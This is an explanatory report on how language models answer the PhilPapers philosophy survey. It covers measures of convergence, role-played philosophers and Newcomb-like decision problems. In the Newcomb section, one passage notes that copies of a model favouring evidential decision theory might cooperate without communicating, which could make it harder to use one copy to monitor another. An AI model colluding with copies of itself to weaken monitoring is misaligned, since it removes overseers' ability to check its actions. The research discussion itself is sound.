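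**Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how far apart two distributions of answers are, so it can compare a group of models with a group of philosophers. The calculation starts by averaging the two distributions, P and Q, into a midpoint M. It then finds how far each is from M, using a quantity called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and averages the two results:

- KL(P, M) = the sum over answers of P × log₂(P / M)
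- JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when two answer distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is not interchangeable with the divergence.

In the 2020 survey, 31 per cent of philosophers chose one box on Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent chose both and about 30 per cent gave other responses. If every model took one box, the divergence between models and philosophers would be about 0.48. If every model took both boxes, the philosophers' most popular answer, it would still be about 0.40. In either case, most of the divergence comes from the models' unanimity and little from which answer they chose. Reporting only the divergence would therefore hide which answer the models chose, which is what readers most want to know.

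The measure also pools all the answers in a group. Suppose one model always takes one box, a second always takes both, and a third always declines to answer. Their pooled answers are the same as those of three models that each choose among these responses at random. Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore cannot distinguish the two groups, though only the first contains three firm, opposed positions.

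Some published figures describe philosophers simulated by models, not the models' own answers. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models answer the PhilPapers questions in the roles of 277 real philosophers, based on details such as their specialisms. They used entropy to measure the variety among the simulated philosophers, and Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how strongly answers to different questions went together in the real and simulated groups. When they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on answers from the 2009 survey, the divergence fell from 0.200 to 0.146, so the pattern of correlations became more like the real philosophers'. But average entropy also fell, from 0.662 to 0.605, so the simulated philosophers disagreed with one another even less than before.

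### Testing for a trend

A test for convergence needs a measure of capability, which should be separate from the philosophical questions and difficult enough that the leading models still get different scores. If they all score close to 100 per cent, the measure can't rank them or show any trend among them. Goel and colleagues chose two general multiple-choice benchmarks partly because the best models had not yet reached the top of either.

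The tester then correlates the models' scores with their answers, and separately checks whether the gap between developers narrows. An invented example shows why both steps are necessary. Three developers each have an earlier and a later model, and the later models score higher on the capability test by the same amount at each company. The figures are the percentage of runs in which each model takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

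| | Earlier model | Later model | Later model if all three odds had risen ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 85 | 69 |
| Developer B | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Developer C | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Average | 50 | 90 | 86 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 60 | 10 | 28 |

The average one-boxing rate has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, and the correlation between capability and one-boxing across the six models is about 0.75. The spread has also shrunk, with the gap between the highest and lowest rates falling from 60 points to 10 and the standard deviation from 30 to 5. But six models are very few, and by the usual significance test, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

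The average and the gap can change independently. If the rates had gone from 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 60, 70 and 80, the average would have risen by 50 points but the gap would have stayed at 20, which is a trend without convergence. If they had gone from 20, 50 and 80 per cent to 45, 50 and 55, the gap would have shrunk as much as in the table, but the average would not have changed and the correlation across all six models would be zero. Developer A's rate would have risen and developer C's fallen, so a tester should also fit a separate trend for each developer.

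Part of the narrowing in the table happens because rates near 100 per cent leave little room to differ. Odds, which have no upper limit, can be used to estimate how much. Developer B's models went from even odds of taking one box to odds of 9 to 1. If the odds for the other two developers had also risen ninefold, A's odds of 1 to 4 would have become 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and C's odds of 4 to 1 would have become 36 to 1, or 97 per cent. The gap between A and C would have shrunk from 60 points to 28, which accounts for 32 of the 50 points by which it fell. The other 18 reflect real movement toward one another, since A's odds rose about 23-fold and C's less than fivefold.

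A tester needs enough runs to detect narrowing beyond what an equal shift in odds would produce. With 20 runs per model, the margin of error on the 10-point gap between 85 and 95 per cent is roughly 18 points, so the true gap could be as large as 28 points and an equal shift in odds could explain the data. With 100 runs per model, the margin is about 8 points, which is small enough to rule that out.

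### What else can look like convergence

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes to choose between, drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number showing how strongly the model favoured it. They then compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that similarity rose with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in score, and the differences within these groups shrank as scores rose. They call this "utility convergence". The outcomes are not philosophical questions, but a study of stated positions could use the same design.

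However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that stronger models chose more decisively and contradicted themselves less often. The rate at which a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. This could also explain the rising similarity, because random variation in two sets of answers makes them look less alike. The observed correlation between two noisy measurements is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a model's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of it. Suppose two models' underlying leanings correlate at 0.8. If each model's reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.4. If a later pair's leanings also correlate at 0.8 but each model's reliability is 0.95, the observed correlation will be 0.76, almost twice as high, even though the later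 models' leanings are no more alike.

A tester can estimate reliability by splitting each model's runs in half and correlating the results from the two halves. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities then gives an estimate of the underlying correlation. On a single question, it helps to look at each model's most common answer. In the table, developer A's models switched from mostly taking both boxes to mostly taking one, while developer C's models favoured one box from the start and became more consistent.

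Research on models' internal activity suggests that similarity scores can mislead. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Even for unrelated models, the scores depend on how many units each layer has, and models with more layers offer more chances to find a matching pair of layers. After correcting for both effects, the paper found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement of models' representations, but agreement on which items lie close together remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result: three widely used scores largely lost their upward trend,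 while three that compare close neighbours kept it.

Researchers make these corrections by shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence between two models, then measuring the similarity that remains. The same method works for stated positions. In the ten-question example, shuffling one model's answers among the questions gives an average agreement of 68 per cent, which is the chance figure in kappa. Repeating this at each level of capability would show whether the chance figure rises as models improve, as it would if stronger models said yes more often.

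Models from one family are also not independent data points. If a company's four models share most of their training, four matching answers may amount to little more than one. In the marking study, kappa was highest between models from the same company, at about 0.74 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with models from other developers in its group. But developer names are an imperfect guide to shared origins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

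Counting pairs of models makes the sample look larger still. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 data points. They therefore calculated their margins of error by drawing a random set of 38 models 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating from the pairs in each set. Drawing pairs at random instead could have made the margins much too small. Their method does treat two models from the same company as independent.

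Linguists face the same difficulty because languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model, a statistical method that splits each language's tendencies into a part shared with its family and a part of its own. In a test of whether two grammatical features go together, this method fitted the data far better than treating every language as independent. The correlation held across families, but the results were inconclusive on whether it held within them. The same method could be applied to AI models grouped by developer, to test whether stronger models take one box more often within each company or whether the companies with the strongest models happen to favour one box. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, the answer will often be uncertain.

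Capability also tends to rise with release date. Later models have learned from more recent text, including discussions of how earlier chatbots answered the same questions, and companies may have trained them with new methods. Greater capability, newer text and new methods could each change a model's answers. A regression can include both date and capability, but their effects will be hard to separate. If the two correlate at 0.9, the standard error on the effect of capability is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

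Comparing large and small models that a company released together would hold the date roughly constant. But the small model may have learned the large one's answers through distillation, which would make a real effect of capability look weaker than it is. Another option is to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort, which changes its scores while its training stays the same. The noisy results from DTBench suggest such a test needs many runs.

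Even a trend that survives these checks may depend on the context in which models are questioned. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shifted with deployment context. The researchers then designed a test of whether the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured are equally unstable. It uses 50 outcomes and five contexts, and puts each pair of outcomes to a model 20 times in every context. A test of philosophical positions could do the same with, for example, a plain chat, a tutoring session and a debate. If the gap between developers narrowed in only one of these contexts, the test would show convergence only there.

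The choice of questions can make models seem to agree more than they do. If five models answered 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, they would all give the same answer to about six, and a report on only those six would show complete agreement. Informal posts run this risk because people are more likely to write about a question when the models' answers surprise them. Anthropic's comparison of company values was biased in the opposite direction, toward disagreement. The PhilPapers Survey is safer because Bourget and Chalmers chose its questions before anyone was comparing chatbots' answers to them.

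A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one with the clearest trend creates a similar bias. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, both on CAPA and on an older measure of shared errors. But the trend was flat on Jensen-Shannon divergence. They had argued that accuracy alone should make models look more alike on that measure, which makes the flat trend harder to dismiss. Researchers can guard against both kinds of selection by publishing their questions and measures before collecting answers, and then reporting every result.

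## Model answers to the professional philosophers' survey

The PhilPapers Survey lets researchers compare language models with one another and with 1,785 philosophers on the same questions. Some researchers ask models for their own answers, to see whether different companies' models take the same positions. Others describe a particular philosopher and ask a model to answer as that person would, to see how well it reproduces the disagreements among real people. Both kinds of study have found less disagreement in the models' answers than in the philosophers'.

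### Models answering for themselves

In January 2025 a user put the survey's 40 main questions to five leading models and published the replies as *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5, xAI's Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1. All five accepted compatibilism about free will, moral realism, and physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. All five would also divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five.

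The four American models gave the same answer to 24 of the 40 questions, if a qualified answer, such as Claude's "agnostic atheism", counts as the unqualified one. The table compares their answers to eight questions with the percentages of philosophers who gave each answer in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). The percentages do not add up to 100 because some philosophers gave other responses and some endorsed more than one answer.

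| Question | Philosophers in 2020 (per cent) | Four American models in January 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59, libertarianism 19, no free will 11 | All compatibilism | Models side with a majority |
| God | Atheism 67, theism 19 | All atheism | Models side with a majority |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62, anti-realism 26 | All moral realism | Models side with a majority |
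| Moral motivation | Internalism 41, externalism 39 | All internalism | Models agree although philosophers are split |
| Meaning of life | Subjective 33, objective 32, nonexistent 16 | All subjective | Models agree although philosophers are split |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39, one box 31 | One box, except Gemini | Most models side with a minority |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism 48, vegetarianism or veganism about 45 | GPT-4o vegan, Claude vegetarian, Gemini and Grok omnivorous | Both groups are split |
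| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 | GPT-4o and Claude virtue ethics, Grok consequentialism, Gemini a mixture | Both groups are split |

Libertarians about free will think that people have free will and that it could not exist if prior causes determined everything. Internalists about moral motivation think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. Externalists think that this motivation also requires a separate desire, such as a wish to be good. Virtue ethics centres morality on good character rather than on rules or results.

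DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology in normative ethics, and the user said this didn't match its answer to the trolley problem, but the two answers are compatible. Bourget and Chalmers found that 63 per cent of philosophers would divert the trolley, about twice the share who favour consequentialism.

Where the four American models agreed, they always agreed on the philosophers' most popular answer. This was true of all 24 questions, even where that answer led by only a point or two, as it did on moral motivation and the meaning of life. The models favoured a less popular answer only on questions that also divided them. On six questions, three of the four did so. Besides taking one box, they said that:

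- abstract objects such as numbers exist
- aesthetic value is subjective
- a name has a meaning beyond the thing it refers to
- a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere
- laws of nature are only descriptions of regular patterns.

Of the six answers, only the one about laws of nature went against a clear majority, since 54 per cent of philosophers think laws are more than patterns. Models that simply reported the philosophers' leading view would also have given the same answers on the 24 unanimous questions, but not these six.

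Four randomly chosen philosophers would agree much less often than the four models did. All four would be compatibilists with probability 0.59⁴, or about 12 per cent, and would give the same answer on moral motivation with probability 0.41⁴ + 0.39⁴, or about 5 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of agreement for all 40 questions gives, roughly, 5 questions with a unanimous answer. Leaving out philosophers who chose none of the listed options raises the figure to about 8, which is still only a third of the number on which the models were unanimous.

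The user published one set of replies from each of the four models, so some replies might change on a second run. Random variation would usually make models look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain the agreement. The prompt, however, could make them look more alike, because it asked what the models would say "if" they had opinions, and that wording might lead a model to give the most respectable view.

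Freeborn's study of frontier models on the 2020 survey had a similar result. According to Northeastern University, he concluded that AI models "tend to compress the disagreement space", meaning their answers cover a narrower range of positions than the philosophers' do. The university's account supports this finding but does not show how large the effect is, because it gives no percentage for the agreement and does not list the prompts.

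The models Freeborn tested did depart from philosophers on diet. They favoured vegetarianism or veganism, which only a large minority of philosophers favour. The models in the January 2025 test split evenly on the question. The difference could come from the choice of models or from the wording, since a model that calls factory farming wrong might pick any of the three diets depending on how the question describes them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose vegetarianism but added that eating animal products can be ethical and that it objected to the suffering industrial farming causes. Gemini 1.5 chose omnivorism but also said that minimising animal suffering was crucial. A survey would record these as opposing answers, although the models' reasons largely overlap.

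Freeborn's models also disagreed with philosophers about which normative concept is most basic, favouring reasons over value. On this view, calling a painting valuable means that there are reasons to admire or protect it. The alternative treats value as basic and holds that people have reason to do things because of the good those things contain or bring about. Few people outside academic philosophy have a view on this question, so the models' answer is harder to explain as a copy of popular opinion.

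Freeborn noticed that the answers tended to fit groups of views he called "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Bayesian rationalists think good reasoning means updating probabilities in light of evidence, and many of them write in online forums where Newcomb's problem is a favourite topic. The effective altruist label fits the models' choices of where to give money. In the discussion of *The AIs seem like EAs*, one participant wondered whether the words "morally speaking" in a prompt had influenced the models, since most people don't phrase questions that way. The reply was that recent models, especially Claude, seemed to keep these preferences when users reworded the question neutrally. That is one person's impression, and it would be easy to test by removing the phrase.

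Freeborn suggests that the models' positions come from training data and from system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Researchers can test the effect of system prompts directly, because developers often let customers use a model without its public chatbot's system prompt. If a model gave the same answers with and without that prompt, the prompt could not explain them.

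Grok also agrees with its rivals outside philosophy. PsyPost reported that Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat ten statements that divide Americans. Scientists regard the answers to some, such as those on creationism, as settled, so well-informed models should give the same reply whatever their outlook. Agreement on moral motivation is more surprising, because nearly equal numbers of professional philosophers take each side.

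### Weaker and stronger models

Neither the January 2025 test nor Northeastern's account of Freeborn's study compares weaker models with stronger ones. The five models in the January test were all among the best their companies then offered, so their answers are evidence only of agreement across developers.

*What does AI believe in?* reports a December 2022 experiment that compared four OpenAI models' answers to the 30 questions of the 2009 survey. The prompt asked which stance on each topic was "more persuasive", and if a model did not choose one, a second prompt asked which was "more rationally justified". The models were weak by present standards. The experimenter had to add the word "philosophical" to the question about zombies because the models had taken it to be about ordinary zombies. Philosophical zombies are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness.

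The strongest model, text-davinci-003, matched philosophers on 16 of the 30 questions, or 53 per cent. The paper names ten on which davinci took the philosophers' side, including free will, physicalism and scientific realism. The other six matches presumably come from questions on which neither the philosophers nor the model had a clear favourite, so the 53 per cent figure probably overstates how often they shared a position. The paper also gives a looser figure of 90 per cent, which counts a match whenever either side has no definite answer. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent by that rule. The rule raised davinci's score a lot because the model often declined to choose. On God's existence, for example, it replied that the matter was up to the individual. The other three models scored about 70 per cent by the same rule.

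The experimenter concluded that more complex models give answers closer to philosophers' answers, but the ranking of models behind this conclusion is unreliable. The paper treats text-babbage-001 as the weakest model and describes it as built on ChatGPT, and it describes the other two smaller models as versions of GPT-2. OpenAI offered all three, along with davinci, as GPT-3 models, and the smallest was text-ada-001. The only reliable comparison is between davinci, the one strong model, and the three weak ones.

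Even so, the individual answers contain a few hints of a trend, especially when GPT-4o's replies from January 2025 are added as a later and much stronger OpenAI model:

- On God, all three smaller models chose theism in reply to at least one of the two prompts. Davinci declined to choose, and GPT-4o chose atheism.
- On moral judgement, all three smaller models preferred non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements do not express beliefs that can be true or false. Davinci and GPT-4o preferred cognitivism, as 69 per cent of philosophers do.
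- On the mind, ada and text-curie-001 chose non-physicalism, and babbage's reply made no sense. Davinci and GPT-4o chose physicalism.

In each case GPT-4o gave the philosophers' more popular answer, and davinci did so on the two questions where it chose a side. Laws of nature were an exception. All four models from 2022 said at least once that laws are more than regular patterns, which is the majority view, while GPT-4o took the minority view. The comparison also mixes two different prompts with two years of changes in how OpenAI trained its models. The weakest models may not have had positions to change, since a model that confuses philosophical zombies with the zombies of horror films may be choosing among words it does not understand. At most, the evidence suggests a trend among one company's models on some questions.

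### Models playing particular philosophers

Social scientists sometimes use language models as stand-ins for people, a method known as silicon sampling. The researcher describes a person to the model, asks how that person would answer a survey, and repeats this for a whole population. Shi and Haupt applied the method to 277 philosophers who had posted their answers to the PhilPapers questions on their public profiles. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a professional philosopher at a certain institution and gave the country and year of the philosopher's doctorate, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight of interest. The model chose from the survey's options, such as accepting an answer, leaning toward it or rejecting it.

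Each question in this test has a correct answer, the one the real philosopher gave, so the test is closer to a measure of knowledge and skill than of attitudes. When GPT-5.1 answers as a theist in the role of a philosopher of religion, its reply gives no information about what it would say if asked for its own position.

The seven models in the study were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small models that anyone can download and run, and a version of one of those small models that Shi and Haupt trained further. The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25. The average variance within a question was 0.062 among the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated ones, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. The gap is smaller when measured in steps, because variance is in squared units. A typical real philosopher was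 about one step from the average answer, and a typical simulated one was between two-thirds and five-sixths of a step from it.

On some questions, a model gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer, which the averages do not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 10 questions and the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 7, including the Sleeping Beauty problem. Other small models favoured one reply. Mistral 7B answered "agnostic" 53.9 per cent of the time, and Qwen 3 4B chose "lean toward" 54.5 per cent of the time. The low variance of these two models may reflect this habit more than any representation of what philosophers think.

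#### Invented specialist effects

Where the models' answers did vary, they often varied in the wrong way, because the models tied philosophers' opinions too closely to their specialisms. In GPT-5.1's answers, for example, specialising in philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with accepting the biological view of personal identity, which holds that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Across four of the models, philosophers of biology were on average 43 percentage points more likely than others to hold this view. Among the 277 real philosophers, the difference was 11 points, small enough to be chance, and the full survey of 1,785 found no significant link. The models seem to have linked the specialism to the view because "biology" and "biological" are similar words.

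The models exaggerated other links that do exist. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points. Shi and Haupt list this link as one the models may have invented, because the gap was only 2 points among their 277 philosophers. But that sample included fewer than five of these specialists, too few to tell, and the full survey suggests that the models exaggerated a real link. GPT-5.1 was also right to link philosophy of religion with theism, which 78 per cent of those specialists accept. But the correlation in its answers was 0.88, too high to reflect the 22 per cent who do not.

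Shi and Haupt point out that the strongest correlation between background and opinion in the full survey was only 0.29, less than a third of GPT-5.1's. Small groups produce larger correlations by chance, so a fairer comparison is with their own 277 philosophers, whose strongest correlation was 0.57. The models' strongest correlations were all higher, from 0.66 to 0.93, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with the full survey suggests.

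These stereotypes did not help the models predict individual philosophers' answers. The question about arguments for theism had the highest variance among the philosophers, 0.17, so predicting the average answer for everybody would have given a typical error of √0.17, or about 0.41. The models' typical error was 0.45. On whether other minds exist, where philosophers hardly disagree, predicting the average would have given an error of about 0.04, against 0.11 for the models. The models' worst errors were on immortality, arguments for theism and politics, where Shi and Haupt think personal conviction matters more than professional training.

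#### How the disagreements fit together

Philosophers' views come in clusters. Physicalists, for example, tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52. Shi and Haupt compared the clusters among real and simulated philosophers using principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which answers vary together. The top six dimensions accounted for 22.4 per cent of the variation among real philosophers and 28 to 34 per cent among simulated ones, so the simulated philosophers' views were easier to summarise. Among real philosophers, the main dimension linked views from several fields, including those on true contradictions, possible worlds, progress in philosophy and whether a person could survive as an upload on a computer. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the questions that contributed most to this dimension concerned consciousness and the mind.

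The comparison of clusters relies on sparse human data, since the 277 philosophers had recorded answers to only 19 per cent of the questions on average. If they had skipped questions independently of one another, a typical pair of questions would have had answers from about 277 × 0.19² = 10 people. The real number is probably higher, because some philosophers answer most questions and others answer very few. Still, correlations from such small groups are noisy, which must explain part of the mismatch between the humans and the models. The sample also overrepresents North America, which accounts for 73.8 per cent of it, compared with 50.4 per cent of the full survey.

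#### What further training repaired

Shi and Haupt then tried to repair Llama 3.1 8B with 3,434 training examples from 226 philosophers who answered the 2009 survey. Each example paired a philosopher's real answer with its opposite, such as "accept" with "reject", and training rewarded the model for preferring the real one.

The training helped most where the model had been worst. Its typical error fell from 0.69 to 0.32 on philosophy of religion and from 0.54 to 0.25 on applied ethics, but rose slightly on philosophy of science, philosophy of mind and logic. The correlations between answers became more like the philosophers' own. However, variance within a question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, further from the human figure of 0.062, and the number of questions on which every simulated philosopher gave the same answer rose from 7 to 15. Disagreement increased on some questions, including whether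 there is a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

The training did not eliminate the stereotyping either. The strongest link between background and opinion weakened from 0.79 to 0.71, but the share of such links that reached statistical significance rose from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent. Among real philosophers the share was about 5 per cent, which is what chance alone would produce. The trained model also gave more replies that were not on the list of options; it answered "combination of views" 2,312 times, up from 686.

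Shi and Haupt offer several explanations for the loss of variety. The model may have memorised its training examples, there may have been too few of them, or the method may teach a model to find one "correct" position for each question. Their design fits the last explanation, because every example presents one answer as better than its opposite. If 60 per cent of philosophers accept a view, most examples about it push the model toward accepting it.

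#### How much of the missing variety is an error

A model can learn how philosophers disagree and still produce too little disagreement. Suppose that 100 philosophers have the same background, and that 60 accept physicalism and 40 reject it. The best single guess for each of them is "accept", so a model that always makes the best guess produces a group with no disagreement, even if it has learned the exact split. Shi and Haupt's method encourages this result because they ran their models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives its most probable reply instead of choosing at random among likely ones. With random choice, a model that had learned the split could have reproduced it. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of the setting to future work.

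Ordinary statistical methods also lose some of the variety in people's answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models predicted people's answers to survey questions in Mandarin, and their predictions had 84 to 85 per cent as much variance as the real answers. A random forest, a standard method that combines many simple decision rules, kept only 72 per cent. The paper therefore argues that language models are not the main cause of the lost variety. But the best model was right only 52.1 per cent of the time, so some of its variety may have been mistakes.

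Stereotyping makes the models' predictions of philosophers' answers worse than this general weakness would suggest. A philosopher's background is a poor guide to most of their opinions, so on many questions a well-informed forecaster making one best guess for each of the 277 philosophers would give almost all of them the same answer. The models' answers varied more than that on most questions, partly because the models assumed links between background and opinion that do not exist. More variance would have made them more accurate only if they had assigned the differing answers to the right philosophers. Better descriptions of each person might help. Shi and Haupt cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues in which models reached 85 per cent accuracy using long interviews with 1,052 people, which contain much more information than a list of specialisms.

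A model's own attitudes may sometimes affect its answers when it simulates other people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real ones from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. The simulated respondents' answers varied less on all 27 questions, with both sampling methods the paper tests. On eight questions, seven of them about ethical norms, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. The paper attributes this partly to the models' uniform answers about serious moral wrongs. Companies train their assistants not to approve of such acts, and that training might still affect a model's answers when it is asked to speak for someone who does approve. Most PhilPapers questions are less charged, but a few, such as those on abortion and capital punishment, could have the same problem.

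#### The study of scientific realism

The 2025 paper *Can Machines Philosophize?* was more favourable to role-playing. It compared the views of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science on scientific realism with those of simulated counterparts. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as quarks. The simulated groups matched the humans closely on average, but they leaned less toward realism, and their answers were more consistent with one another.

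The greater consistency resembles Shi and Haupt's finding that their simulated philosophers' views fitted together too neatly. The two papers reach different overall verdicts mainly because *Can Machines Philosophize?* judged success largely by averages, while Shi and Haupt looked at individuals and the variety among them, where the models did badly.

The result on realism also shows why role-played answers should not be read as a model's own. When asked for their own answers in January 2025, all four American models chose scientific realism, with no sign of reluctance. A model playing hundreds of scientists and philosophers gave less realist answers than the real scientists and philosophers did. The two tests used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the two tasks need not produce the same results.

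Role-playing studies show that models have learned about rival positions and, roughly, which philosophers hold them. For example, GPT-5.1 could give the theist's answer when the prompt described a philosopher of religion. The agreement that Freeborn found, such as models all choosing atheism for themselves, therefore doesn't come from ignorance of the alternatives. The same studies also give a reason not to replace a panel of philosophers with one model playing all the parts, because the simulated panel would agree more than the profession does.

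More capable models do not seem to represent philosophers' disagreement better. GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but its simulated philosophers had almost the same variance (0.026, compared with 0.027 for GPT-4o). It was also slightly worse at matching the philosophers' pattern of correlations, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.322, compared with 0.309. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, did better than both, at 0.200, before any further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest variance of the seven models, so the developer may matter more than the model's size. The study includes only one pair of models from the same developer at different levels of ability, so it cannot settle whether progress makes models better or worse at representing disagreement.

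## Newcomb-like problems

Three of the four American models tested in January 2025 took one box in Newcomb's problem. Later tests found even more one-boxing, and researchers have used DTBench to check whether it becomes more common as models improve.

DTBench covers a family of problems that Epoch AI describes as situations in which an agent's decision gives information about how similar agents, such as copies of it, will behave. One example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets one point if both cooperate and none if both defect. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting, because it earns one point more whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating, because the other copy will almost certainly make the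 same choice. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperating, because one decision procedure produces both choices.

Language models could face such problems in practice because companies run many copies of the same model. Anthropic gives this as its reason for testing its models' decision theory. Models that favour EDT might cooperate with one another without communicating. That could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another, but could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

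### When taking one box pays

How good must the predictor be before EDT recommends one box? Let M be the uncertain prize, K the sure one, and p the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the person makes. Someone who takes one box gets M if the predictor was right. Someone who takes both gets K for certain, and M as well if the predictor was wrong. The expected payoffs according to EDT are:

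- one box: pM
- both boxes: K + (1 − p)M

One box is worth more when pM > K + (1 − p)M, which simplifies to 2pM > M + K, or:

p > (M + K) / 2M

With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy p exceeds 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. If the uncertain prize is only $1,001, the threshold rises to 2,001 / 2,002, or about 0.9995, so a predictor that errs once in a thousand attempts is not accurate enough. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the same thresholds because it also assigns probability p to the prediction matching the person's decision.

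A predictor might be better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that the box is full when the person takes one box, and b the probability that it is full when the person takes both. EDT recommends taking one box when a − b exceeds K / M, which is 0.001 at the usual stakes. A predictor who always forecasts "one box" is right about every one-boxer, but a and b both equal 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

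CDT recommends taking both boxes regardless of the predictor's accuracy or the size of M. Lowering M to $1,001 therefore cannot change a CDT answer, but it can change an EDT or FDT answer.

A person who is unsure which theory is right may also take one box because of the stakes, as the essayist Brian Tomasik has pointed out. With a perfect predictor, taking one box gains $999,000 if EDT is right and loses $1,000 if CDT is right. Someone who weighs these amounts by their confidence in each theory will take one box if they are more than 0.1 per cent confident in EDT. If the million dollars were replaced by $1,001, they would have to be more than 99.9 per cent confident. This reasoning makes the disputable assumption that a dollar matters equally under both theories, but it shows that one-boxing for a million dollars is weak evidence of a commitment to EDT or FDT.

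### Small tests and the $1,001 prize

The 2025 blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* tested nine models from seven companies on Newcomb's problem, and all nine chose one box. Mistral Small at first declined, saying that an AI has no preferences, but chose one box when told it had to choose. GPT-4o treated its own inclination to take both boxes as evidence that the second box was empty. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to playing against a perfect copy of itself. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a predictor could model it because, as an AI, it was deterministic. Some of the reasoning resembled functional decision theory (FDT), but no model named the theory.

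Google's Gemini 1.5 took both boxes in January 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took one in this test. Those are single replies to different prompts, so they are only weak evidence of a change. In the blogger's small pilot on the twin prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem. If that result replicates, some models don't answer Newcomb's problem by applying a general rule that they also use in similar cases.

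In the early 2026 test of seven models, all seven took one box. When asked whether they would change their answer if the prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes, while Gemini 3 kept its answer but became much less confident. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was 99 per cent accurate, which makes one box worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and both boxes worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. It was 95 per cent confident in taking both boxes, compared with 70 per cent confident in taking one box when the prize was $1 million.

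Grok 4 calculated nearly the same payoffs and still took one box. By the formula above, EDT and FDT recommend taking both boxes for a $1,001 prize at 99 per cent accuracy, as does CDT, so Grok's answer fits none of the three theories. The tester suggested that Grok's answer was more principled than DeepSeek's because it did not change with the prize, but EDT and FDT both require DeepSeek's switch.

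Claude Opus 4.5 said that its answer should not change, because taking one box would still bring $1,001 instead of $1,000. That is correct only if the predictor is almost never wrong. Claude added that one-boxing had appealed to it partly because of the size of the original prize, and that taking both boxes was more tempting when the prize was $1,001. A model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate, but this one fits Tomasik's point about stakes.

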